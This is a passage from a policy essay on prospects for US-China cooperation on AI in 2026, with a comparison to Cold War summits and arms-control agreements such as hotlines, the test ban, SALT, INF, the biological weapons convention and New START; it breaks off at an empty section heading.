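The most serious suspicion is that the United States would use advanced AI to dominate China. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" through AI and wrote of an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Amodei doesn't speak for the American government, and by September 2026 he was calling for the industry to slow down. But Trump's claim that the winner of the AI race will "win" does little to reassure Beijing. If Chinese leaders believe it, they have the same reason to race as he does.

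### Where both could gain

The two governments are most likely to face a trust dilemma over warnings about AI incidents. A government that received warnings but never gave any would avoid some embarrassment and keep a few secrets, but it would risk retaliation for an attack it had not ordered. Incidents also recur, so a government that hid one could expect the other to share less about the next. Exchanging warnings is worthwhile even if the two sides trust each other only a little.

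Keeping dangerous abilities away from terrorists is harder, although both governments say they want it. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and Fudan's researchers count their spread among China's strengths. A joint limit on such releases would reduce Beijing's influence and lose Chinese companies customers, while the leading American companies mostly keep their best models closed anyway. Beijing would probably want something in return, most obviously access to chips. Harding warns against that trade, so the two countries could fail to agree on how to share the burden of a limit even if it would make both safer.

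Trump's stated views make a deal on the pace of AI development unlikely. Roussel and colleagues argue that growing fear of losing control is bringing a joint pause closer, but their evidence is mostly open letters, polls and new institutions from 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office. Even if Xi preferred a joint slowdown, he couldn't bring one about while Trump believed that racing alone was better. A penalty for cheating could change that calculation, but the two governments haven't announced one.

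## What does a meeting of leaders add to talks between officials?

Officials can reach important agreements without their leaders meeting. State Department historians studied the five US-Soviet summits from 1955 to 1967 in a 1983 paper, now in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Important History Pre-1987*. During those years the two countries agreed on a hotline, a limited ban on nuclear tests and a treaty on Antarctica, none of which they began or concluded at a summit. The hotline is the closest Cold War equivalent of the incident channel for AI, so Trump and Xi probably don't need to meet again to get the channel working.

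Advocates of a leaders' summit claim that presidents can commit their states where officials cannot. The claim rests partly on rank, since a president can overrule everyone else in his government, and partly on the value of meeting in person. The evidence about rank is stronger.

### What a summit is supposed to do

A summit sets a deadline. If the Treasury wants to offer China something on chips and the Commerce Department objects, the two departments can go on disagreeing for months, but that is harder when the president has to give Xi an answer on a known date. Druckman and Wallensteen (2017), in *Summit Meetings*, call such meetings "action-forcing events". They add that the effect may come later, when officials speed up talks the leaders have endorsed.

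Presidents can also trade a concession on one subject for a concession on another. An official responsible for AI safety can't offer China lower tariffs, and a trade negotiator can't make commitments about how the Pentagon will use AI. A deal that exchanged limits on open-weight models for access to chips would probably need both presidents' approval.

A public promise should be harder to drop than a private one, because a leader who breaks it looks weak or dishonest. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon tested a version of this idea on members of the Israeli parliament. Both public commitments and costs already paid affected how the legislators judged a leader's resolve. But resolve is a willingness to stand firm, and someone who expects a rival to carry out a threat may not expect him to keep a promise to cooperate. The political damage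 from breaking a promise also depends on whether anyone at home wants it kept. Many of Trump's critics in Congress want a tougher line on China, so they may not object much if he lets a promise on AI lapse.

Finally, a leader may learn in person whether the other leader is sincere. This would be very useful in a trust dilemma, but it is the most disputed of the claimed benefits.

### Expertise without authority

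The presidents' involvement matters more for AI than for most subjects because, in both countries, most of the people who understand frontier models lack the authority to make decisions about them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published in July 2026, calls this the "expertise-authority gap".

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows more than any other US agency about testing these models, but it can't stop a release and can test companies' models only if they agree. It is also politically weak. In April the White House pushed out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations. Bessent has the president's backing and leads the talks with China, but the Treasury has little background in AI and his staff is small. The National Security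 Agency has influence and technical skill, but an intelligence agency is an awkward choice for a first round of talks with Beijing.

In China, the Cyberspace Administration approves generative AI services for release, the industry ministry handles technical standards, and the security ministries and the army have their own interests. No body both specialises in the risks of frontier models and has authority over the others. The Foreign Ministry represents China abroad but lacks the expertise and rank to direct those agencies. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of research institutes. Several of its members test models, but the association itself doesn't, which makes it a less natural partner for the American centre than it might seem.

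If Beijing used the incident channel to report that an American company's AI agent had entered a Chinese network, Washington would need someone who could tell what the agent was likely to do next and someone who could make the company shut it down. These people probably work in different agencies now, and it is unclear whether anyone has the power to force a shutdown.

Asia Society largely blames this gap for the end of the Geneva talks of 2024, and ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* notes that Foreign Ministry officials, rather than technical experts, led the Chinese delegation. The gap can't be the whole explanation, because the two sides had also quarrelled over chips, and Asia Society itself regards mistrust as fundamental. But it helps explain why an endorsement by two presidents, which in Asia Society's words "produces a channel rather than a process", led to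 only one meeting.

Only a president can settle which agency is in charge, which supports the claim that presidents have to be involved. But each president can settle this at home without meeting the other, so a summit helps only if they have to decide before it takes place.

### Can leaders read each other?

Theories of bargaining often treat private assurances as "cheap talk", since an insincere leader would offer the same ones. Holmes (2013), in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, argues that leaders can learn more about each other's intentions in person than these theories predict, because the human brain has specialised processes for inferring intentions from face-to-face cues. He bases this on mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when we act and when we watch someone else perform the same action. *Mirror Neurons and Social Cognition* argues that these cells play a fairly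 minimal role in how people understand one another. If that is right, Holmes's explanation is much weaker, though leaders might still read each other well by some other means.

*The Personal Touch* (Hall and Yarhi-Milo, 2012) makes the more modest claim that leaders judge sincerity partly by personal impressions, and not just by actions that would be hard to fake. Its main cases are Neville Chamberlain's view of Germany in the late 1930s and Ronald Reagan's view of the Soviet Union in the late 1980s. Chamberlain, the British prime minister, came home from Munich in 1938 believing he could trust Hitler, who occupied the rest of the Czech lands within six months. Reagan decided, correctly, that he could do business with Mikhail Gorbachev. The cases are good evidence that leaders rely on their impressions, but they give little reason to think the impressions are accurate.

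In *Social bonding in diplomacy*, Holmes and Wheeler (2019) concede that their earlier work had a "positivity bias" because it concentrated on meetings that built understanding and trust. They propose four conditions for a good relationship: the leaders are physically together, keep outsiders out, focus on the same thing, and share a mood. Officials can arrange a private room but can hardly arrange a shared mood, so the theory is better at explaining why a meeting went well than at predicting whether one will.

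Even if Trump read Xi accurately, he would learn only part of what he needs to know. He might correctly conclude that Xi fears losing control of AI but still not know whether Chinese agencies could recognise a dangerous model before its release.

Druckman and Wallensteen tested more broadly whether meetings improve relations. They compared the number of meetings between American and Soviet or Russian leaders each year from 1943 to 2014, just over 100 in all, with the wars in which either country took part. After the Cold War, years with more summits also tended to have more wars. For American wars, the correlation was 0.77 in the year before the summits and 0.80 in the year after, where 1 would be a perfect match. Wars seem to prompt leaders to meet, but the meetings don't seem to reduce wars. However, the study counts a ten-minute conversation the same as a three-day conference, and it leaves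 the effect of summits on arms control for later research. Its results are a reason to expect little from frequent meetings in general, but weaker evidence about whether a particular meeting could help with a particular problem.

### Five Cold War meetings

John F. Kennedy met the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, six weeks after the failed American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba. The State Department had advised him not to meet Khrushchev until he had proved himself as president, according to the historian David Reynolds in *The prime minister as world statesman*. *JFK Was Completely Unprepared For His Summit with Khrushchev* (Little, 2018) cites a biographer who thinks poor preparation was the main problem. Kennedy had briefing papers, including one on the attitude he should adopt (CVCE, *US position during the Vienna meeting*, 1961), but the State Department's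 historians describe the advice he received as abundant and conflicting. Much of it dealt with Khrushchev's personality, and none of it gave the two men an agreement to complete.

Kennedy and Khrushchev made progress on the conflict in Laos, which Kennedy told congressional leaders was the most important subject of the first day (*Memorandum of Conversation* (1961)). But they increased the tension over Berlin, and Kennedy told a reporter that Khrushchev had "savaged me". The Atlantic Council recounts that Soviet-backed East Germany began building the Berlin Wall a little more than two months after the meeting, and that the Cuban missile crisis followed in October 1962.

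Holmes and Wheeler see strong evidence that dominating Kennedy at Vienna helped persuade Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba, and Reynolds says the meeting prompted the decision. They may overstate Vienna's effect. Khrushchev already considered Kennedy young and inexperienced, and the Bay of Pigs had reinforced that view. The State Department's historians also suggest that Kennedy gave journalists an overly grim account of the meeting to win support for defence spending and a firm stand on Berlin. Vienna probably still did harm by confirming the opinion Khrushchev already held.

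Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, while Kosygin was in the country for a United Nations session. The State Department's historians call the meeting hastily arranged and title their account of the discussions "Talking Past One Another". Johnson wanted both countries to limit their defences against nuclear missiles, because each would respond to the other's defences by building more missiles. Kosygin rejected this and saw nothing wrong with weapons that protected people.

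Moscow accepted such limits in a treaty five years later. Glassboro's contribution to that treaty is impossible to measure, because a new American president and more than two years of official negotiations came in between. Kosygin also agreed at the meeting to pass an American message to North Vietnam, but it had no effect.

Before the **Moscow** summit of May 1972, by contrast, officials did most of the negotiating. Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, had been meeting the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in private for three years. Official delegations were negotiating over missiles at the same time, and when they could not agree whether to limit defences alone or offensive missiles as well, Kissinger and Dobrynin worked out a compromise, which the two governments announced in May 1971. Kissinger also flew secretly to Moscow a month before the summit, and Nixon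 and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had only a few points left to settle before they signed. Druckman and Wallensteen classify the meeting as symbolic, their category for summits at which leaders mainly sign what others have negotiated.

The leaders' main contribution came before they met. Dobrynin took Kissinger seriously because he spoke for the president, and the date of the summit gave both men a reason to finish. But Kissinger kept much of their back-channel negotiation from the American delegation, whose experts might have caught mistakes. The back channel brought authority to the talks partly by leaving out experts, which would be a bad trade-off in talks on AI.

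Reagan and Gorbachev's meeting in Geneva in November 1985 was the first between American and Soviet leaders in six years. State Department historians had written their study of earlier summits in July 1983 as background for a possible meeting. American and Soviet arms negotiators had been at work since March 1985, and Secretary of State George Shultz went to Moscow two weeks before the summit. The leaders did not agree to cut missiles, but they jointly declared that nobody could win a nuclear war and agreed to visit each other's countries.

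The Cambridge alumni magazine, CAM (2016), nonetheless treats the 1985 Geneva summit as the catalyst for the missile treaty of 1987. Oxford University Press (2016) describes such summits as "journeys of reconnaissance", on which an ideological enemy comes to seem less alien. That fairly describes what Reagan gained, but the gain depended on who the Soviet leader was. Gorbachev already wanted to reduce the nuclear danger, and Geneva helped Reagan to see this. Holmes and Wheeler quote two scholars who think that with a different Soviet leader, Reagan might have remained an anti-Soviet ideologue.

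They met again in **Reykjavik** in October 1986, on about three weeks' notice. According to Druckman and Wallensteen, the leaders were on their own most of the time, and Gorbachev accepted in principle a sweeping proposal on missiles from Reagan, who then came under pressure to withdraw or modify it. The meeting broke down over the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile defence, which Gorbachev wanted to confine to the laboratory. Many people at the time saw the meeting as a missed historic chance.

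Officials then turned part of what the leaders had discussed into the 1987 treaty, which abolished a class of missiles. They could do this only because Gorbachev dropped his demand in February 1987 that missile defence be settled at the same time. Even so, Reykjavik is the best evidence among the five cases that leaders' meetings are valuable. Negotiators had worked on these missiles on and off since 1981 without success, and in two days the leaders learned that both would accept far deeper cuts than their officials had thought realistic.

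### Useful and harmful summits

Preparation clearly helps, but who takes part matters more than how much of it there is. Before the 1955 Geneva summit, the Americans, British and French set up working groups in London, Washington and Paris and agreed on common positions. The summit produced no agreement on any of its four subjects. The Western governments had prepared thoroughly with one another but had done little to narrow their differences with Moscow. Kissinger and Dobrynin worked together to narrow the differences between their governments, which left their leaders with a short list of decisions.

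Even at Reykjavik, where the leaders improvised so much, they were discussing a subject that both governments had studied for decades, and they had brought experts with them. A group led by the American negotiator Paul Nitze and the head of the Soviet general staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, worked through the night and resolved several disputes. Both men understood the weapons and had the authority to make concessions. Asia Society finds that combination of expertise and authority missing on AI in both Washington and Beijing.

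Follow-up also mattered. Reagan and Gorbachev met five times while Reagan was president, and their officials kept working between meetings. Kennedy and Khrushchev never met again, nor did Johnson and Kosygin, so neither president had a chance to correct a bad impression or build on a vague one.

Even a well-prepared summit can do harm if one leader wants to test or embarrass the other. This is hard to rule out in advance, which is one reason Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, distrusted summits, as the Heritage Foundation's *Superpower Summitry and Its Perils* recalls. Five cases are also too few to separate the effect of good preparation from that of a Soviet leader who wanted an agreement. Governments usually prepare more carefully for a summit when they expect it to succeed.

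### What the Trump-Xi meetings have added

The 2026 meetings have been useful so far, mainly because they revived official talks that had been dormant for two years. The Washington summit also served as a deadline, since the trade teams discussed AI just before it and the two governments then announced the incident channel. The November deadline for further talks seems to have achieved less. Staffing the channel is harder than announcing it because each government must decide who is in charge, and neither is known to have done so.

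The presidents could have traded concessions across many subjects. CSIS expected them to discuss trade, investment, AI, Taiwan and the war with Iran in September. There is no public sign that either offered a concession on another subject in return for one on AI. In November, Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. A worse provocation ended the 1960 Paris summit, when Khrushchev walked out after Eisenhower refused to apologise for sending spy planes over the Soviet Union. Xi still met Trump, perhaps because he wanted other things from the meeting. A broad agenda can protect talks on AI in this way.

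The AI promises are weak as public commitments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Summing Up the Trump Summits* warns that the lack of an agreed record is "a recipe for future friction". If Xi did promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, he could break the promise with few consequences, because his government has never said he made it.

The lack of a record also makes it easy to mistake politeness for agreement. Reynolds points out that politicians are skilled at seeming to agree but slow to notice when someone does it to them. He describes how Tony Blair several times left meetings with George W. Bush convinced that Bush had come round to his view, then realised hours later that Bush hadn't. Trump may have made the same mistake when he said that Xi "seemed to like" the term "super intelligence" and claimed that China too wants to leave the technology alone.

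The Christian Science Monitor's *Helsinki* contrasted Trump's 2018 meetings with Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un with the more carefully prepared summits of his predecessors, and warned that he might make concessions before he had definite results. As far as is publicly known, he has not done so on AI. His meetings with Xi so far look more like Geneva in 1985 than Vienna, in that both leaders want to keep talking but have settled little. But Geneva became important because of the work that followed it, and the equivalent work on AI has hardly begun. Meeting more often won't make up for this. Miami would be Trump and Xi's fourth meeting in eight months, while Reagan and Gorbachev took more than two years to hold four.

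### Would a summit on AI alone do better?

A summit devoted to AI would give the presidents hours to discuss a subject that has had to compete with tariffs and Taiwan for their time. It would also pressure each government to bring the people who test models and to decide beforehand who speaks for it.

However, AI is hard to separate from other issues. China brought up American technology restrictions at the 2024 Geneva talks, even though those talks were only about AI. An AI summit that included chips would also be a trade negotiation, but without chips Trump would have much less to offer Xi. A summit held only to discuss AI would also raise expectations, and the two leaders would find it harder to hide a failure.

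The lack of expert support is a more serious problem. If Xi proposed a limit on open-weight models over dinner, Trump would need advisers with the expertise to tell him by morning whether it would work and the authority to negotiate the details. Reagan had such people in Reykjavik. Asia Society expects the two countries to need at least one or two years to develop a lasting arrangement for AI, with technical exchanges under political supervision. A separate summit would make more sense once officials have got far enough in that work to reach a disagreement that only the presidents can resolve. Until then, a longer session on AI at a summit already planned, such as Miami, would bring most of the same benefits with less risk, if technical experts from both countries help prepare it.

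## How well did Cold War weapons agreements work?

The weapons agreements that Washington and Moscow have made since 1963 have had mixed results. Their hotlines have survived every crisis so far. Treaties with inspections led to deep cuts in weapons, but every treaty that limited the two countries' strategic missiles has now ended. The ban on biological weapons did worst, because the Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret weapons programme. That failure matters most for AI because biology, like AI, has so many civilian uses that weapons work can pass for ordinary research.

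### Emergency lines

The United States and the Soviet Union had discussed ways of preventing accidental war since the 1950s, but the United States did not propose an emergency link as a stand-alone measure until December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. They signed an agreement on 20 June 1963, according to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*. The hotline was a teletype circuit, not a telephone. Each government had to keep its end running and deliver messages promptly to its leader, and an annex settled the route, the equipment and the costs.

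The 1963 hotline agreement did not list the emergencies that would justify using the line. The United States had argued that such a list was neither necessary nor desirable. The AI incident channel has no published threshold for use either, but that alone need not make it useless. However, the United States and the Soviet Union had settled the hotline's practical details before they signed, and the line opened 71 days after the signing. By 4 December 2026, 71 days had also passed since the Washington summit, with no sign that the AI channel was working.

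According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, nobody sent a substantive message on the hotline until 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Johnson and Kosygin exchanged 20 messages in six days. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American naval ship, which Israel said was an error. American carriers in the Mediterranean launched aircraft towards the ship, which Moscow could have mistaken for an attack on Egypt. Johnson told Kosygin that investigation was "the sole purpose of this flight". The message reached Moscow within seven minutes, and Kosygin replied about an hour later that he had passed it to Egypt's president.

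Johnson's message was not quite true. *Telegram From the Commander of the Sixth Fleet (Martin)* (1967) shows that the American fleet's commander had authorised his pilots to use force "including destruction as necessary" to protect the ship. He had also ordered the strike aircraft back 37 minutes before Johnson's message went out. Johnson may not have known either fact. The hotline let him reassure Kosygin quickly, but it gave Kosygin no way to check what he read.

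Two days later, on 10 June, the Soviet government used the hotline to threaten steps "including military" if Israel did not stop fighting. According to Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*, Johnson's advisers had the Russian text checked to confirm that it contained the word "military". Johnson then turned the fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean, and his CIA director expected Soviet submarines to report the turn to Moscow at once. FAS credits the hotline with preventing misunderstanding of American fleet movements in 1967. This fits the Liberty episode, but the fleet movement on 10 June was a signal to Moscow.

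Leaders can't use such a line to send thousands of routine notices. In 1987 the two governments agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet Defence Ministry. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, trace the idea to a group led by two American senators, which in 1983 proposed centres where officials would manage crises and discuss nuclear doctrine. Reagan and Gorbachev set experts to work on the idea at Geneva in 1985. The centres they agreed on had a much narrower role, which was to provide a secure channel for notices that other agreements required, such as warnings of missile launches. CIA reports from the talks suggest that the Soviet side insisted on keeping to nuclear matters.

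The narrow version of the risk reduction centres lasted. FAS's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* counts 1,800 messages in 1988, their first year, and 15,000 in 1997, by which time the American centre also handled messages under agreements with many other countries. Staff test the line to Moscow every two hours. Because the messages follow agreed formats, officials can send them without asking a superior each time.

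The clearest example of the channel's value is from 11 September 2001, when the United States put its forces on high alert. The Pentagon's link to Moscow was down, but the American centre told its Russian counterpart that the alert was "not directed at Russia". Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with January 1995, when Norwegian scientists told Russia's Foreign Ministry that they would launch a research rocket. The notice never reached the officers who watched for missiles, and President Boris Yeltsin's forces went on alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov plausibly assume that a notice sent through the Russian centre would have reached the right people, but they concede that little public evidence shows the centres have prevented an accidental war.

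The link to Moscow stayed open after Russia invaded Ukraine, but it lost most of the information it had carried. *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia* (Hammer, 2023) reports that after Russia suspended its last nuclear treaty with the United States in 2023, American officials expected Russian notices to fall below a tenth of the 2019 level. The AI channel could carry little information from the start, because the United States and China have no other AI agreement that would give them something to report.

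### Conduct at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships and aircraft regularly harassed each other. The destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in May 1967, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American carrier. Washington proposed talks in 1968, and the two sides signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972, during the Moscow summit (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*).

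The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement sets rules for how naval crews behave but does not limit weapons. It forbids crews to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships, requires them to signal their intentions, and has the two navies meet every year to review complaints. It needs no inspectors because the crews can see violations themselves. American naval officers reported far fewer serious incidents in the years that followed. Relations also improved in the early 1970s, so the agreement does not explain the whole decline, but the navies kept meeting after relations worsened again.

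The agreement did not stop deliberate provocation. In 1988 two Soviet ships rammed American warships that were asserting a right of passage in the Black Sea, and in 2016 Russian jets flew within about ten metres of an American destroyer in the Baltic. It was most useful against risks that neither government wanted its captains to take. Similar rules for AI agents would also need a way to identify whose agents they are, which is seldom in doubt with warships.

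### Nuclear tests

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in the air, under water and in space. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished it in ten days that July, after nearly five years of trying for a complete ban. Those earlier talks failed mainly because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. Underground tests can resemble earthquakes, so the United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Leaving out underground tests removed the problem, since each side could detect tests elsewhere with its own instruments.

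Neither country tested in the air again, although some underground explosions leaked radioactive material across borders. The treaty benefited public health. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimated that the world's average yearly dose from fallout peaked in 1963 and had fallen by about 95% by 2000. But the treaty did little to slow the arms race, because both countries carried out more tests after it than before, nearly all of them underground.

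France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. They ran few tests compared with the superpowers' earlier ones, so the treaty still prevented most of the fallout. An AI agreement between two countries might not limit harm as well, since a single copied model could do harm anywhere.

### Limits on missiles

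The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) took two and a half years and led to two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two missile defence sites, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. An interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, leaving the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054. Both sides relied on satellites to check compliance and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

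The freeze had a serious loophole because it limited launchers but not warheads. In 1970 the United States had begun deploying a missile that carried three warheads, each with its own target, and it did not want to give up that advantage. The Soviet Union deployed similar missiles within a few years. During the 1970s the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled, and the Soviet number grew even faster. Both governments largely observed the limit, but the danger it was meant to contain increased. A cap on AI compute could fail in the same way if developers learned to get much more capability from each chip.

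The ABM Treaty did better. It stopped both countries from building nationwide defences, the issue they had disputed at Glassboro. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one, and in 1989 Moscow admitted the violation. Satellites could find a building of that size without Soviet permission. The treaty survived the violation, but once the Cold War rivalry had ended, the United States withdrew in 2002 to build defences against smaller powers.

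### Destroying weapons, with and without a treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Inspectors watched missiles being destroyed, visited bases at short notice, and kept watch for years outside a missile factory in each country.

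The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 Washington publicly accused Russia of having tested a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied it and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could fire such missiles. The treaty had no court or penalty that could settle the dispute, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. Trump complained that Russia had cheated and that China, which had never been a party, could build as many of these missiles as it liked. Any two-country deal on AI carries the same risk if a third country gets close to the frontier.

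In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev made large cuts to their nuclear forces without a treaty. After a failed coup in Moscow, Bush feared that the Soviet government might lose control of its smaller nuclear weapons. On 27 September he announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range ground-based missiles and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. These Presidential Nuclear Initiatives covered many thousands of weapons, more than most treaties have. American forces completed their withdrawals by mid-1992.

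They could move so fast because neither promise was binding and nobody negotiated inspections, but this also made the promises weaker. Washington later accused Russia of keeping some of the weapons it had promised to eliminate, but had no agreed way to check. Russia still has more tactical weapons than the United States, and *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) quotes an American official who in February called this an "intolerable disadvantage". Parallel announcements suit steps that each government would be content to have taken alone, as Bush probably would have been, but they are less suitable when a government would regret its restraint if the other side cheated.

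### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons. States agreed never to develop, produce or keep biological agents in types and quantities with "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also had to destroy any stocks or convert them to peaceful use within nine months of the treaty taking effect in March 1975. The convention bans agents by purpose because the agents and the equipment used to produce them also have peaceful uses. A laboratory that makes an anthrax vaccine has to grow anthrax, and the same fermentation tanks can produce medicines or weapons.

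The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain, France and China each had a veto. The United States accepted the lack of inspections partly because it had little to lose. Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before the treaty existed, because he thought they added little for a country with nuclear weapons.

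The Soviet Union helped write the convention and was one of the three governments that kept its official text. It already had a biological weapons programme, which it greatly expanded after signing. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, which appeared to develop vaccines and other medical products. Its scientists secretly worked alongside the army's own laboratories to prepare anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases for use in weapons. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

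Western governments did not learn the size of the Soviet biological weapons program by checking compliance with the treaty that banned such weapons. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the evidence was ambiguous enough that the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, an influential supporter of the ban, thought the Soviet story plausible. After the Cold War, his team disproved it by mapping where the victims had been and showing that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

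The decisive information came in 1989 from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of Biopreparat's institutes. Washington and London confronted Gorbachev privately, and in January 1991 American and British experts visited four Soviet sites, where their hosts hid evidence and denied everything. Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop. Russia then agreed to reciprocal visits with the United States and Britain, but the arrangement broke down within a few years and Russia never opened its military laboratories. The State Department has said since 2021 that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

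Distrust was part of the Soviet motive. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. Nixon's decision was genuine, but there were no inspections that might have convinced Moscow. In a trust dilemma, a promise that nobody can check fails to reassure the side that most needs reassurance. The Soviet government also saw a chance to be the only power with a large arsenal of such weapons, and the risk of getting caught was low.

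From 1995 to 2001, governments tried to repair the convention by negotiating rules for declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft. It argued that visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose the secrets of drug companies and American defensive research. Some of that was self-serving, but both worries were reasonable. A visitor to a laboratory may see equipment that has a legitimate civilian explanation, and the more closely he looks, the more commercial secrets he learns. A Chinese inspector in an American AI company would raise the same problems.

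The convention helped make biological weapons shameful. No government now admits to having them, and any that built them would have to hide the work from its own people and much of its scientific community. But the effect of this shame is hard to measure, and it didn't restrain the Soviet Union. Like the convention, Trump and Xi's reported promise to keep humans involved in military decisions concerns what a system is for, and software that only advises a commander may look much like software that decides for him.

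### From New START to Shenzhen

New START was the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear arsenals. Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed it in April 2010 after nearly a year of negotiations. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, according to *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026). The warhead limit was about 30% lower than that of a 2002 treaty, which had added no verification of its own. Under New START, inspectors could arrive at short notice and count the warheads on a missile, which no earlier treaty had allowed. But the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

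The Obama administration won enough Republican votes in the Senate for New START only after it offered a larger budget for the American nuclear weapons complex, $85 billion over five years. Both countries met the treaty's limits by the deadline of February 2018. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2023 Putin suspended both inspections and data exchanges in response to American support for Ukraine. In January 2025 the State Department, which no longer had inspections or Russian data to rely on, judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit at times in 2024 but had not exceeded it by a large amount.

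New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did, and Trump had called this a good idea, but Liang reports that the United States never formally answered. Russia's foreign minister said his country would observe the limits as long as the Americans did. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months. The Russian newspaper Kommersant later wrote in *Садитесь, тройка!* (2026) that no tacit understandings or negotiations remained.

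Binding limits on nuclear weapons have lapsed before, although *After New START* (2026) and many other accounts call the present the first time without them since the early 1970s. The SALT I freeze formally lapsed in 1977, and the Senate never ratified its successor. The US and Soviet governments still said they would stay within the agreed numbers, and broadly did so until Reagan abandoned them in 1986. An informal limit can therefore last for years, but those governments were negotiating or had a signed text to refer to, whereas in 2026 Washington wants a different kind of treaty that would cover all Russian nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal.

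China refuses to take part in such negotiations. It has more than 600 warheads and says the United States and Russia, which have over 5,000 each, should cut theirs first, according to Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, says China has never been party to any agreement limiting strategic nuclear arms. This is a bad sign for a cap on AI, where China is also behind. The comparison isn't exact, since the gap between Chinese and American AI models is much smaller than the gap between the two countries' arsenals.

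Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, in the first summit between the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers. They issued a one-page declaration. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) shows four points, and the first three concern UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the leaders "reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set no timetable for it. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

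The Shenzhen declaration repeats a sentence about nuclear war that Reagan and Gorbachev used in Geneva in 1985, as Ozimek (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*. In 1985 negotiators were already working on treaties, but no such talks were under way at the time of the Shenzhen meeting, and the leaders announced none. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, writes that the text would fit on an index card and belongs in the trash. That is too harsh if the promised dialogue takes place, because China has long avoided discussing nuclear limits with the US and Russia. Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis. This was left out of the declaration, but it suggests that Beijing is more willing to discuss emergency lines than numbers of weapons.

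The declaration has an advantage over what Trump and Xi said about AI on the same day because all three governments put their promises on record, publishing nearly identical versions that differ mainly in the order of the leaders' names. Since the US and China were willing to publish a joint text, the lack of one on AI means that they either did not try to write it or could not agree on what it should say.

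### Would they have done it anyway?

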